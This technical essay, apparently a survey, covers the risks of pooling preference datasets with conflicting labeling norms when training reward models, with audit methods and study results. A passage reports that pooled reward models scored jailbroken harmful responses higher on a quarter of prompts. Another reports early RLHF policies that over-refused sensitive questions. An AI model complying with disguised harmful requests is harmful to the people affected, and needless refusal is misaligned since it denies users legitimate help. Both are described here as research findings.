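- **Noise invariance:** how much accuracy remains after flipping some of the labels at random.
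- **Information content:** how much the two responses in a pair differ, according to a text-embedding model. Pairs in HH-RLHF are much more alike than pairs in UltraFeedback.

All three describe one dataset at a time, so they cannot detect that two datasets rank the same responses in opposite orders. In the flipping experiment, reward models trained with 30% of the labels reversed kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, and their predicted probabilities moved toward 50%. A conflicting source that supplied 30% of the labels might reduce overall accuracy just as little, though its reversals would be systematic rather than random.

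Comparing each source with an outside reward model has a similar limit. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that one such model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and two other datasets. If two sources each match the outside model on 75% of the same pairs, they could disagree with each other on anywhere from none to half of them.

### Training on one source and testing on another

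The next check takes some computing time but still needs no new labels. The developer sets aside test pairs from each source, trains a separate copy of the same small model on an equal number of pairs from each, and tests every model on every test set. In the resulting square table, the diagonal shows how well each model predicts labels from the source it was trained on, and the other cells show how well it predicts labels from the other sources.

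A reward model that has learned nothing relevant to another source's labels gets about 50% of them right. To score far below that, it must have learned something that predicts those labels in reverse. Bai and colleagues saw this in 2022, when models trained on only one half of HH-RLHF scored far below chance on the other half.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained small reward models on each half of HH-RLHF and tested them on public benchmarks. The table gives the models' average accuracy on four of the tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

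| Training data | Better answers to ordinary instructions | Refusals of dangerous requests | Answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous | Correct answers over superficially helpful ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 95.6% | 0.2% | 91.4% | 23.5% |
| Harmlessness half | 15.9% | 95.8% | 5.8% | 74.3% |

The 0.2% may reflect either an order conflict or the limits of the helpfulness data. The helpfulness labels come from conversations in which people asked for ordinary help, so the model may have learned that answers are better than refusals and applied this to requests its labelers rarely saw. Conflicting norms are a less likely explanation for the last column. Labelers who want helpful answers presumably don't want misleading ones, so the helpfulness model has probably learned a superficial cue.

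Accuracy far below 50% therefore shows that a model learns opposite habits from the two sources, which is reason enough to worry about training one network on both. It is weaker evidence that the two groups of labelers would choose opposite winners from the same pair. That evidence is stronger when the training source contains the disputed kind of prompt. Arena, for example, contains many toxic requests, and Movva and colleagues' reward model, trained on Arena votes, chose correctly on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety items, where guessing would score 25%.

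Accuracy near 50% is ambiguous. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) reports such a table for five datasets, in which models with no preference training scored 47–55%. A cell in this range may only reflect different coverage, but it can also hide a conflict. A model that is right on 80% of everyday prompts and 20% of dangerous ones averages 50% if the two are equally common. Splitting each cell by type of prompt would expose this, provided each type has enough test pairs. The 95% margin of error is about 2 points with 2,000 pairs and 10 points with 100.

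### Labeling the same pairs under every norm

The most direct test is to have people label a shared sample of pairs under each norm. The sample should include pairs from every source, and the labelers should not know which source each pair came from. At least two people should label each pair under each norm. The developer then counts the pairs on which the two norms produce opposite winners, and counts ties separately.

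A dataset's labeling norm can be hard to reproduce. For UltraFeedback, it means running the original rubric with the original version of GPT-4. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers mostly used their own judgment, so new labelers can only approximate their norm.

The required sample size follows from the usual formula for estimating a proportion. If the expected reversal rate is $p = 0.10$ and the desired margin of error is $m = 0.03$ at 95% confidence, then

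$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}{0.0009} \approx 385.$$

That is the number of *usable* pairs. If a pair counts only when the labelers under each norm agree among themselves, many pairs will drop out. In the study described below, 27.6% remained. At that rate, the developer would need about 1,400 pairs, or 5,600 labels for two norms with two labelers each. If none of the 385 usable pairs reversed, the true reversal rate would probably be below 0.8%.

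The overall rate of conflict can be low even when the datasets conflict sharply on a rare kind of prompt. If dangerous requests make up 3% of the pool, a random sample of 385 pairs contains only about a dozen of them. It is better to sample more heavily from the prompts that looked suspicious in the quicker checks, then weight the results by each group's true share of the pool.

### Experts and crowdworkers on MultiPref

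Jha (2026) ran a test of this kind on existing data in *Whose Gold?*. The main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons of responses from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each comparison on a five-point scale that allowed ties. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, so Jha focused on the 2,885 where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers also agreed with each other.

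The expert and crowd labels differed on 23.6% of these items. In most of these cases one group called a tie and the other chose a winner, but on 9.2% of the items the groups chose opposite winners. Jha found similar rates in a second dataset, MT-Bench, by comparing labels from the benchmark's authors with labels from recruited experts. On 246 unanimous items, the two groups' labels differed 30.5% of the time, and the groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

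Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum because unanimous items are probably the easier ones. Including the other items requires a rule for when two labelers in the same group disagree, and the result depends heavily on that rule. In the table, "A, tie, B" means a split group gets whichever of its two labels comes first in that order.

| Rule for split groups | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
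|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Count as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| B, tie, A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, tie, B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| A, B, tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |

A reversal rate is hard to interpret without its tie-breaking rule, because the same labels can yield 2.5% or 29.8% depending on the rule. The change in ranking under one rule seems to be an artifact, because MultiPref's labels favor the second response by 1.78 to 1 and the mirror-image rule did not change the ranking.

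Under the other rules, the experts and the crowd ranked the six models identically, because a model's gains and losses largely cancel over thousands of items. Jha shows that this was partly luck. Switching from one group to the other typically changed the gap between two models' win rates by 2.6 percentage points. Two neighboring models were only 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the items, at least one model changed rank 28% of the time. The estimated chance of a rank change rises to 86% for ten models spread evenly over the same range, and to 99.97% for twenty. These estimates assume that the shifts are independent and roughly normal, which is hard to confirm with six models.

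An unchanged model ranking is therefore poor evidence that two sources are safe to pool, because a reward model trains on individual labels rather than on each ranked model's average. Scattered label reversals may partly cancel during training too, since the reward model generalizes across similar pairs, but reversals concentrated in one kind of prompt will not.

Jha's tests of AI judges also bear on using a language model to relabel data to save money. All three judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of the items. One judge gave the same verdict on only 47% of items when only the output format changed. A developer who uses a judge should keep its format fixed, show it the responses in both orders, and compare its labels with those of people working under each norm.

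### Norm differences, carelessness and ambiguous prompts

Even the 9.2% does not show that experts and crowdworkers apply different norms. Suppose everyone follows one norm and independently picks the better response 80% of the time. Two labelers will both be right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%. With two labelers in each group, both groups will be unanimous on 46% of all pairs and will choose opposite winners on 5%. So about 11% of the usable pairs, those on which both groups are unanimous, would reverse by chance alone.

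The 80% figure is realistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgments after three days and chose the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. Two independent choices that each favor the same response 80% of the time would also match 68% of the time.

A better test compares disagreement *between* norms with disagreement *within* them. If labelers under one norm choose the first response with probability $p$, and labelers under the other choose it with probability $q$, then

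$$\underbrace{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}_{\text{disagreement between norms}} - \underbrace{\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]}_{\text{average disagreement within norms}} = (p-q)^2.$$

Conflict between two norms can be measured as the rate at which labelers using the same norm agree, minus the rate at which labelers using different norms agree. The difference is zero if both groups choose each response equally often, however noisy the labelers are. If one group chooses the first response 90% of the time and the other 10%, agreement is 0.82 within groups and 0.18 between them, a difference of 0.64. The calculation needs only two independent labels per pair under each norm, and it can use every pair, including those on which a group splits.

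A positive result may still reflect only a difference in scale, since rates of 95% and 65% also give 0.09. To confirm an order conflict, the developer can send the reversed pairs to new labelers. In the one-norm example, two new labelers per group would unanimously repeat a reversal only 2.6% of the time. If the norms conflict and labelers in each group pick that group's favorite 80% of the time, the new labelers would unanimously repeat it 41% of the time.

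Having annotators label some pairs twice helps to detect carelessness. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that this is fairer than checking annotators against an expert, because an annotator with unusual but consistent preferences still passes. Someone who is always consistent when careful, but flips a coin on 20% of pairs, will match their earlier answers 90% of the time. Checking against an expert would also take a lot of labeling, roughly 100 to 500 pairs per annotator on three of the four datasets they examined, even under favorable assumptions, because most of the choices were close.

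The method assumes that careful annotators rarely change their minds, but the 68% figure suggests that they often do. Slight preferences were less stable in that experiment, so repeating a pair is more informative when the annotator first expressed a strong preference. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a good way to repeat pairs, although its annotators rated how similar two responses were instead of choosing the better one. They saw the pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order, which would also expose anyone who always clicks on the left. They also saw some pairs of identical responses, to check that they were reading.

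When careful labelers following the same norm disagree, the prompt is probably ambiguous or the responses are about equally good. How often they disagree varies by topic. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labeled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. Disagreement between two sources therefore needs a separate baseline for each topic.

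Written reasons can show what the labelers disagreed about. If one labeler rejects an answer because it "helps with something illegal" and another prefers it because it "answers the question", they are applying different norms. If both reasons concern accuracy, one labeler has probably made a mistake. But reasons are often too brief to distinguish these cases. Movva and colleagues found that 60% of annotators' explanations matched at least one of the features their method detected in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features.

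### Datasets without annotator identities

Most of these comparisons require several labels on the same pair and a record of who gave each one. Jha could not run the test on PRISM because only one participant rated each conversation, or on HelpSteer2, which provides averaged scores without annotator identities. An average rating of 2 might come from three people who all chose 2, or from people who chose 0, 2 and 4. Without identities, nobody can tell which labels came from the same person, or whether a cluster of reversals comes from a whole group or from one careless person.

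Annotator identities can also reveal conflicts inside a single source. In Community Alignment, annotators choose answers with bullet points far more often than answers written in paragraphs. Because the dataset records who labeled what, Movva and colleagues could estimate that 18% of annotators have the opposite preference.

Filtering can remove evidence of conflict even when several people labeled every pair. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators usually compared each pair and wrote down their reasons. Their raw agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. It rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues removed 10% of the pairs with the same kind of filter as in HelpSteer3, and another 22% whose average grade was close to a tie. This procedure would exclude a pair with grades of −3, −1, 2 and 3, where two annotators preferred the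 first response and two preferred the second. A conflict between norms would produce this pattern, so an audit should use the unfiltered labels wherever they are available.

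## What happened when preference datasets were mixed

Developers can't predict how much a conflict between two datasets will harm training just from knowing that it exists. Researchers have been measuring the harm since 2022, and their results look contradictory at first. In some experiments pooling barely reduced accuracy, while in others the pooled model did no better than chance. The experiments from before 2025 are dated, because most of them used models that are weak by current standards, but several compared pooled and separate training directly, which makes them easier to interpret than much of the later work.

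### Helpfulness and harmlessness in varying proportions

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on eleven mixtures of their helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, ranging from 100% helpfulness to 100% harmlessness in steps of 10%. Every mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, so combining the two kinds did not add data that could offset a conflict between them. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

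Models trained on only the helpfulness comparisons or only the harmlessness comparisons scored far below chance on the other kind. In the largest models, accuracy rose steeply once the mixture contained a little of each, then stayed almost flat over a wide range of proportions. The smallest models improved more gradually toward a distinct best mixture, so the proportions mattered more for them. Model size mattered in the same way when the researchers kept the data fixed and gave the harmlessness comparisons more weight in the loss. Raising that weight from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest.

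Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model may first work out which kind of conversation it is scoring and then apply the matching standard. In terms of the pooled win rate, each source's share of the whole dataset gives way to its share among prompts like the current one:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sum_s q_s(x)\, p_s(a \succ b \mid x)$$

Here $q_s(x)$ is the probability, given the prompt $x$, that its label came from source $s$. In the lock example, the helpfulness labelers prefer full instructions to a refusal 98.2% of the time, and the safety labelers do so 0.2% of the time. If the wording of a request makes it 95% likely that the label came from the safety source, the pooled rate is about 5%, close to the safety labelers' own rate, instead of the 49% in the equal pool.

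The two halves of HH-RLHF mostly contain different kinds of prompt, so the experiment mainly shows a coverage problem. A model can solve it by telling the prompts apart, and larger models are presumably better at that. Prompts from a dataset of summary comparisons were even easier to tell apart from the others, since they all asked for a summary of an article. Large models trained on this dataset and HH-RLHF together did as well on each as models trained on that dataset alone.

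A reward model that predicted both kinds of label accurately did not guarantee a good policy. Earlier in the project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. When Bai and colleagues compared the policy's scores with those of responses in the training data, its harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail, while its helpfulness scores were still ordinary. Training had over-optimized harmlessness, which was easier to satisfy because a simple refusal scores well on a dangerous request.

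The labeling method made this worse. The workers had picked the more harmful response, so the model learned what to avoid but had few examples of a thoughtful answer to a dangerous request. This is another gap in coverage, and test pairs drawn from the same data would not reveal it. The researchers partly fixed the policy by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

### Why Llama 2 had two reward models

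A year later, Meta trained two reward models instead of one for its Llama 2 chat models, one for helpfulness and the other for safety (*Llama 2*, 2023). Zeng and colleagues explain that different aspects of quality trade off against each other, which makes it hard for a single reward model to do well on all of them. Bai and colleagues had measured the same tension, although their largest model coped with it fairly well.

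Meta trained each of its two reward models on data labeled under more than one norm. After what *Llama 2* calls "extensive experimentation", the developers trained the helpfulness model on all of Meta's helpfulness data, plus equal parts of its safety data and open-source data. The safety model's training data was 90% safety comparisons, including Anthropic's harmlessness labels, and 10% helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness comparisons presumably helped it rank two responses that were both safe. Even with separate scores, Meta still had to choose a mixture for each model, but an error in one model's mixture would not directly distort the other model.

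### Jailbreaks and the pooled score

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the pooled score on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. These prompts often make the request look like a legitimate task, so the right norm is hard to recognize. The researchers trained one reward model on each half of HH-RLHF and a third on both halves. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one.

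| Training labels | Jailbroken response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Adding the harmlessness labels more than halved the jailbreak rate but lowered helpfulness accuracy by 4.4 points. The pooled model still scored the harmful response higher on a quarter of the prompts, a rate roughly midway between those of the two specialized models. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that combining two competing objectives in one reward model is one cause of jailbreaks.

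This looks like a coverage difference turning into an order conflict. When a request is plainly dangerous, the model can use the prompt to apply the harmlessness norm. A disguised request also resembles the helpfulness data, so labels from both norms affect its score, and the norms favor opposite responses. The experiment does not prove this explanation. The pooled model may have handled unusual prompts badly in general, and the harmlessness model's low rate may reflect high scores for all refusals rather than recognition of jailbreaks. A risk-averse scoring method trained on the same pooled labels lowered the rate to 13.4%, so at least some of the pooled model's failures were avoidable.

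The figures show which responses the reward model scored higher, but nobody trained a policy on these scores to see how often it would comply. The harmlessness model was at chance on helpfulness pairs, whereas Bai and colleagues had earlier found such models far below chance. The two groups used different models and training setups, and it is unclear which difference was responsible.

### Five datasets, pooled and separate

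Zeng and colleagues broadened the comparison in 2023 to five sources: the two halves of HH-RLHF, the OpenAssistant conversations (OASST1), OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons of answers written with the help of a web browser, and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. They sampled about 40,000 training pairs from each, repeating pairs from the smaller datasets. They then compared separate reward models, each trained and tested on one source, with a single model trained on all five sources and with the average of the five separate models' scores.

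Besides accuracy, they measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's predicted preference probabilities and the observed frequencies. They sorted the test pairs into ten bins by predicted probability and computed

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{observed frequency}_m - \text{average prediction}_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of pairs in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. If a model predicts 80% on a group of pairs and is right on 75% of them, that group contributes a gap of 0.05.

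The accuracies in the table are averages calculated from the five per-dataset figures, because some of the averages printed in the paper do not match those figures.

| Base model | Accuracy: separate | Accuracy: pooled | Accuracy: averaged scores | Calibration error: separate | Calibration error: pooled | Calibration error: averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 65.5% | 62.6% | 54.9% | 0.036 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
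| Pythia 2.8B | 65.4% | 64.0% | 54.8% | 0.034 | 0.046 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 7B | 69.4% | 70.1% | 58.2% | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.9% | 70.9% | 53.4% | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.047 |

Pooling lowered average accuracy by about 3 points for the smallest model but did not lower it for the two largest. The size of the test sets alone gives each average a margin of error of about 1 point. Only the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF lost accuracy at every model size. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they lost 1.4 and 0.9 points, while WebGPT gained 4.9. WebGPT was the smallest dataset, with about 17,000 original training pairs, so it probably had the most to gain from the other datasets' labels.

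This comparison favors pooling more than the one with fixed totals does. The pooled model trained on about five times as many pairs as each separate model, so the benefit of extra data could have hidden some of the harm from conflicting labeling norms. The improvement with size is also not purely an effect of size, because the two smaller models belong to an older family than the two larger ones.

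#### Worse calibration at the same accuracy

In the largest model, pooling left accuracy unchanged and doubled the calibration error. A difference in scale between the datasets would have this effect. The careful restaurant critic picks the better of two neighbors 88% of the time, and the distracted critic does so 73% of the time. A single score trained on equal numbers of their labels predicts about 80.5% for both. It still picks the better restaurant every time, so its accuracy doesn't suffer, but its prediction is about 7.5 points off for each critic. The error would vanish if calibration were measured on both critics' labels together, so a developer has to measure it for each source separately.

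Zeng and colleagues also suggest that training on mixed data exaggerates the score gaps, but their counts of extreme gaps only weakly support this. On the helpfulness test pairs, the unusually large gaps in favor of the correct response averaged 0.63 in the smallest pooled model and 0.87 in the model trained on helpfulness alone. On the harmlessness pairs in the 7-billion-parameter model, the pooled gaps were larger, at 1.21 against 1.07. Bai and colleagues had found that a model trained on both halves of HH-RLHF was slightly underconfident, which would be expected if conflicting labels partly cancel. Whether pooling makes a model overconfident or underconfident probably depends on the data sources and on how long training lasts.

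Poor calibration can also affect the policy, since the policy responds to the size of the score gaps. Zeng and colleagues found that a reward model trained with their reweighting method, MORE, had about the same accuracy on HH-RLHF as the pooled one but half the calibration error. They then used each reward model to pick the best of four responses for further training. GPT-4 rated the policy trained with MORE's picks better in 45% of comparisons and the other policy better in 32%. The two reward models may also have differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence that better calibration helps.

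#### The failure of averaged scores

Averaging the five separate models' scores gave an accuracy between 53% and 58%, barely above chance. The researchers take this as evidence of conflicting preferences, but differences in scale and coverage could also explain much of the low accuracy. On a pair of summaries, only one of the five models has learned anything about judging summaries, and the other four contribute scores that are partly arbitrary. Suppose that one model scores the better summary 1 point higher, while the score differences from the other four are random, each with a standard deviation of 1. The combined noise has a standard deviation of 2, so the better summary gets the higher total only 69% of the time. The result is worse if one of those four models uses a larger scale.

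The separate reward models did well when each scored its own kind of data, so the failure is not an argument against using them. But it does limit where the advice of Shirali and colleagues, to train a model for each type of labeler and average the scores, applies. In their setting, every type of labeler judges the same kinds of prompt, so every model's score is relevant. A developer with datasets on different topics would first have to decide which models' scores to use for a given prompt.

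### Opposite labels on the same pairs

Large models could fit conflicting norms when the datasets differed in coverage, because the prompt often revealed which norm applied. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024) removed this cue in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*. They used UltraFeedback's ratings to simulate two kinds of user, one who always chose the more helpful response and one who always chose the more honest one, and kept only the pairs on which the two disagreed. A standard reward model trained on the mixed choices averaged 50% accuracy across the two groups, while models trained on one group's choices did much better on that group.

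No other result was possible for a single score. Whichever response gets the higher score, one user agrees and the other disagrees. More generally, suppose the two groups choose opposite winners on a fraction $c$ of the pairs, and the smaller group supplies a fraction $w$ of the labels. If everyone always follows their own norm, then

$$\text{highest possible accuracy} = 1 - c\,w.$$

With $c = 1$ and $w = 0.5$, this gives 50%. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and colleagues used artificial options on which two equally common kinds of user disagreed roughly half the time. The formula gives 75%, which matched the standard model's accuracy. A model that was also given ten earlier choices by the same user reached 97%, so the standard model was limited by missing information about the user.

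Ordinary datasets have far less than 100% conflict because good qualities tend to go together. Kobalczyk and colleagues model this by assuming that each response's helpfulness and honesty follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The conflict rate is then $\tfrac{1}{2} - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, so it falls from half of the pairs when there is no correlation to a quarter when the correlation is 0.7. At that correlation, a single score can match up to 87% of the choices of two equally sized groups.

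Human labels are also noisy, which makes the effect of conflict even harder to see in accuracy figures. If labelers pick their own norm's favorite with probability $p$, conflict lowers accuracy by $c\,w\,(2p-1)$. With the 9.2% reversal rate from Jha's test of experts and crowdworkers as $c$, equal groups ($w = 0.5$) and $p = 0.8$, the loss is 2.8 points. A pooled model could therefore follow the wrong norm for half the labelers on nearly a tenth of all pairs, and its average accuracy would still be close to the figures for the five datasets.

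A policy trained directly on pooled labels can be less accurate than a separate reward model. Shirali and colleagues repeated their test, which used three artificial types of reader, with direct preference optimization. After training on pooled labels, the scores implied by the policy agreed with the readers' true average on about 67% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for the separate reward model. Keeping only unanimous labels raised both figures by 4.3 points, so something other than conflicting labels caused most of the gap between the two methods.

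#### A shared norm among conflicting goals

Pairs on which everyone agrees can still be useful when preferences conflict on other pairs. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) studied simulated users who had different goals but all wanted to avoid danger. In one task, some users wanted a simulated robot to stay still and others wanted it to run fast, but all of them wanted it to keep out of forbidden areas. The first group supplied ten times as much data as the second.

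The single reward model ranked safe behavior above unsafe behavior, following the norm both groups shared. The two groups ranked the robot's speeds in opposite orders, and the model gave much higher scores to what the majority wanted. A second task, with a simulated animal that could run forward or backward, had the same outcome.

Lin and Brown prove both halves of this pattern for unlimited data. If the penalty for danger is large enough to outweigh any difference in goals, every user prefers every safe course of action to every unsafe one, and so does the learned score. They also give a condition under which one group decides the whole ranking. Let there be $T$ possible courses of action, and let $N$ be the smallest number that the group ranks between any two courses on which users disagree. The learned ranking matches that group's ranking completely if its share of the data exceeds

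$$\frac{T-1}{N+T}.$$

With 100 courses of action and a share of 10/11, as in the experiment, the majority is guaranteed to dominate if every disputed pair has at least nine others between them in the group's ranking. If some disputed pair is adjacent in that ranking, the guarantee requires a share above 99%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller majority can also dominate.

The safety result depends on all the datasets agreeing, and pooled preference datasets often don't, since Arena voters tend to penalize refusals that HH-RLHF labelers reward. A single score reliably preserves a rule that all the sources follow, but it may lose one that only the smaller source follows.

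### Human votes and labels from an AI judge

Preference datasets are often pooled because human labels are scarce and AI labels are cheap. In the most relevant recent experiment, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) took about 155,000 votes from Arena users and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label the same response pairs. They then trained a reward model with half a billion parameters on 45,000 human votes, on 110,000 Gemini labels, or on both sets combined, which had no pairs in common.

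When every training pair had equal weight, as is usual, the human votes alone gave the lowest test loss, Gemini's labels alone gave the highest, and the mixture fell in between. The mixture included all 45,000 human votes, so adding 110,000 further labels had increased the loss. When the researchers instead learned a separate weight for each pair from a small set of trusted examples, the mixture did better than either source alone.

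Both kinds of label covered the same sort of prompt, so differences in coverage were not the main problem, and a model could not use the prompt to infer who had done the labeling. This leaves open whether Gemini preferred different responses or was just more decisive, because the test loss penalizes overconfidence as well as wrong rankings. Suppose Gemini and the human voters agree about which response is better on every pair, but humans choose it 73% of the time and Gemini 98%. On new human votes, a model fitted to human votes would have a loss of 0.58, one fitted to the mixture 0.71, and one fitted to Gemini's labels 1.07. A difference in scale alone can therefore rank the models as the experiment did, although early stopping would have reduced the overconfidence in practice.

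The test labels apparently came from a curated set of Arena votes on expert prompts, which favors training data from Arena voters. The experiment therefore shows that Gemini's labels were a poor substitute for human labels in predicting human votes, but not that Gemini's judgments were worse.

Driss and colleagues also tested how well a model trained on Arena votes predicts comparisons made under a different norm. They trained on all 155,000 votes and tested on science, mathematics and coding comparisons labeled by qualified people or checked automatically. The loss was 0.663, hardly better than the 0.693 of a model that always predicts 50%. Both the prompts and the norm differed, so coverage and order problems may have combined. Learned weights lowered the loss to 0.557 without adding any training pairs, which means that the votes contained useful information that training with equal weights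 had failed to use.

Noise was a third problem in the same study. Adding votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users raised the loss, especially when there were few genuine votes. Random clicking only weakens the signal, as an extreme scale difference does, but a coordinated attempt to promote one model would also create order conflicts.

### When more varied data helped

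Several experiments found that more varied data clearly helped, mostly where sources filled gaps in each other's coverage. In 2022, Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test using only helpfulness labels. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models, and another on the same number of comparisons, split evenly between those early responses, better ones selected by a reward model, and responses from policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. The labeling norm was the same throughout, so the gain came from showing the reward model a wider range of quality, including the good responses it would have to compare later.

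*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a larger example, combined datasets from different publishers. It used direct preference optimization to train eight language models on each of five datasets and on UltraMix, a filtered mixture of all five. For every model, UltraMix gave the highest average score across 14 benchmarks, 1.1 to 2.5 points above the best single dataset. The table shows some results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

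| Preference data | Programming (HumanEval) | Science questions (ARC) | Average of 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 55.0% | 50.1% |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 70.7% | 45.1% | 50.2% |
| TuluDPO, the best single dataset overall | 67.2% | 57.9% | 54.0% |
| UltraMix | 69.1% | 58.7% | 56.0% |

Training only on preferences about code raised programming scores by almost 13 points but lowered scores on science questions by nearly 10. Training on the mixture kept most of the programming gain and avoided the science loss. The code preferences didn't cover enough other kinds of tasks, and pooling fixed that. Programming requests also usually make it obvious which kind of answer is wanted.

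The result is less informative about conflicting norms because the researchers kept only pairs on which an outside reward model agreed with the original label, which removed many potential conflicts before mixing. The main comparison also lacks a model trained on all five datasets without filtering, so it cannot separate the effect of pooling from that of filtering. Most of the benchmarks use questions with correct answers, so they would not detect changes in refusal rate or answer length, where labeling norms tend to differ.

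The mixture's performance depended on what the filter removed. A first version with 170,000 pairs did worse than TuluDPO on programming and on following precise instructions. Adding 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, then 3,000 pairs of information-seeking and reasoning questions, raised the Llama model's average from 54.2% to 56.0%. The researchers chose these additions by looking at which tasks the first version underrepresented, which can't be determined from the quality of individual pairs or the certainty of their labels.

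### Why the findings differ

Model capacity explains part of the disagreement, but only for sources that a model can tell apart. More parameters helped Bai and colleagues because their two kinds of conversation looked different. When the same pairs have opposite labels, a larger network can only learn the even split more exactly. The choice of weights has also mattered when training larger models. Driss and colleagues learned weights with a small model, then used them to train reward models with up to 7 billion parameters on Arena votes mixed with 5,000 technical comparisons. The weighted versions still beat the unweighted ones.

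The largest model in the experiments described here is still the 52-billion-parameter one from 2022; the newer experiments stop at about 8 billion. Modern models interpret text much better for their size, so they can probably recognize a norm from subtler clues in the prompt. That should make coverage differences less harmful than the early results suggest, but it gives no reason to expect less harm from order conflicts between sources with similar prompts, such as human and AI labels on Arena conversations.

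The choice of measurement matters just as much. An average over a large test set can hide a conflict concentrated in a few pairs. If pooling lowers accuracy from 75% to 25% on 3% of the test pairs, overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, which could pass for noise in most of these studies. A test made up entirely of such pairs would show the full 50-point drop. The same reward model can therefore show a serious failure on one test and a small loss on another. Siththaranjan and colleagues found a serious failure because they looked at jailbreaks, while Zeng and colleagues, who included the same HH-RLHF labels in their pool, measured accuracy on ordinary test pairs and found a small loss.

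## Keeping one score by rescaling, reweighting or relabeling the sources

When datasets disagree, a developer can still train a single reward model on them by rescaling, reweighting or relabeling the sources. Rescaling gives each source its own noise level, reweighting changes how much each source or label counts, and relabeling replaces some of the labels. Rescaling can correct a difference in scale but not a conflict over which response is better. Reweighting and relabeling can settle such a conflict only by favoring one norm over another, so someone has to decide which norm should prevail.

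### A temperature for each source

Rescaling adds one number per source to the Bradley-Terry model. If $\beta_s$ is the temperature of source $s$, the chance that its labelers prefer response $a$ to response $b$ is

$$P_s(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta_s\,[\,r(x,a) - r(x,b)\,]\big).$$

All the sources share the scores $r$. A high temperature means decisive labels, and a temperature near zero means labels close to coin flips. (Many machine-learning texts divide by the temperature instead, which reverses its meaning.)

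A difference in scale between two sources doesn't change the pooled ranking if they contribute labels in the same proportions for every pair, but it can make the ranking wrong if they label different pairs. For example, volunteers might compare answer A with answer B, while a more decisive AI judge compares answer C with B.

| Comparison | Labeler | Temperature | True gap | Win rate | Gap learned by pooling |
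|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | Volunteers | 1 | 1 | 73% | 1 |
| C over B | AI judge | 4 | 0.5 | 88% | 2 |

Ordinary pooling treats both temperatures as 1, so it turns the judge's 88% into a gap of 2 and ranks C above A. With the correct temperatures, the judge's gap shrinks to 2/4 = 0.5 and A ranks first. If the starting model produced A and C equally often, a policy trained on the pooled scores with $\eta = 1$ would produce C 2.7 times as often as A. With the corrected scores, it would produce A 1.6 times as often as C.

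The labels in this example don't determine the temperatures. A temperature of 4 with a gap of 0.5 predicts that C wins 88% of the time, but so does a temperature of 1 with a gap of 2. More labels on the same two pairs would not help. The ranking depends on the temperatures, since A is ahead of C only if the judge's temperature is more than twice the volunteers'.

Both groups therefore need to label some of the same pairs. Suppose they both compare B with a fourth answer that is half a point better. The volunteers choose the fourth answer 62% of the time and the judge chooses it 88% of the time. These rates give log-odds of 0.5 and 2, whose ratio is the ratio of the temperatures. With 400 labels from each group, the 95% interval for this ratio runs from about 2.6 to 6.2, which is enough to put A above C. The shared pairs need a clear winner because win rates near 50% give almost no information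 about the ratio.

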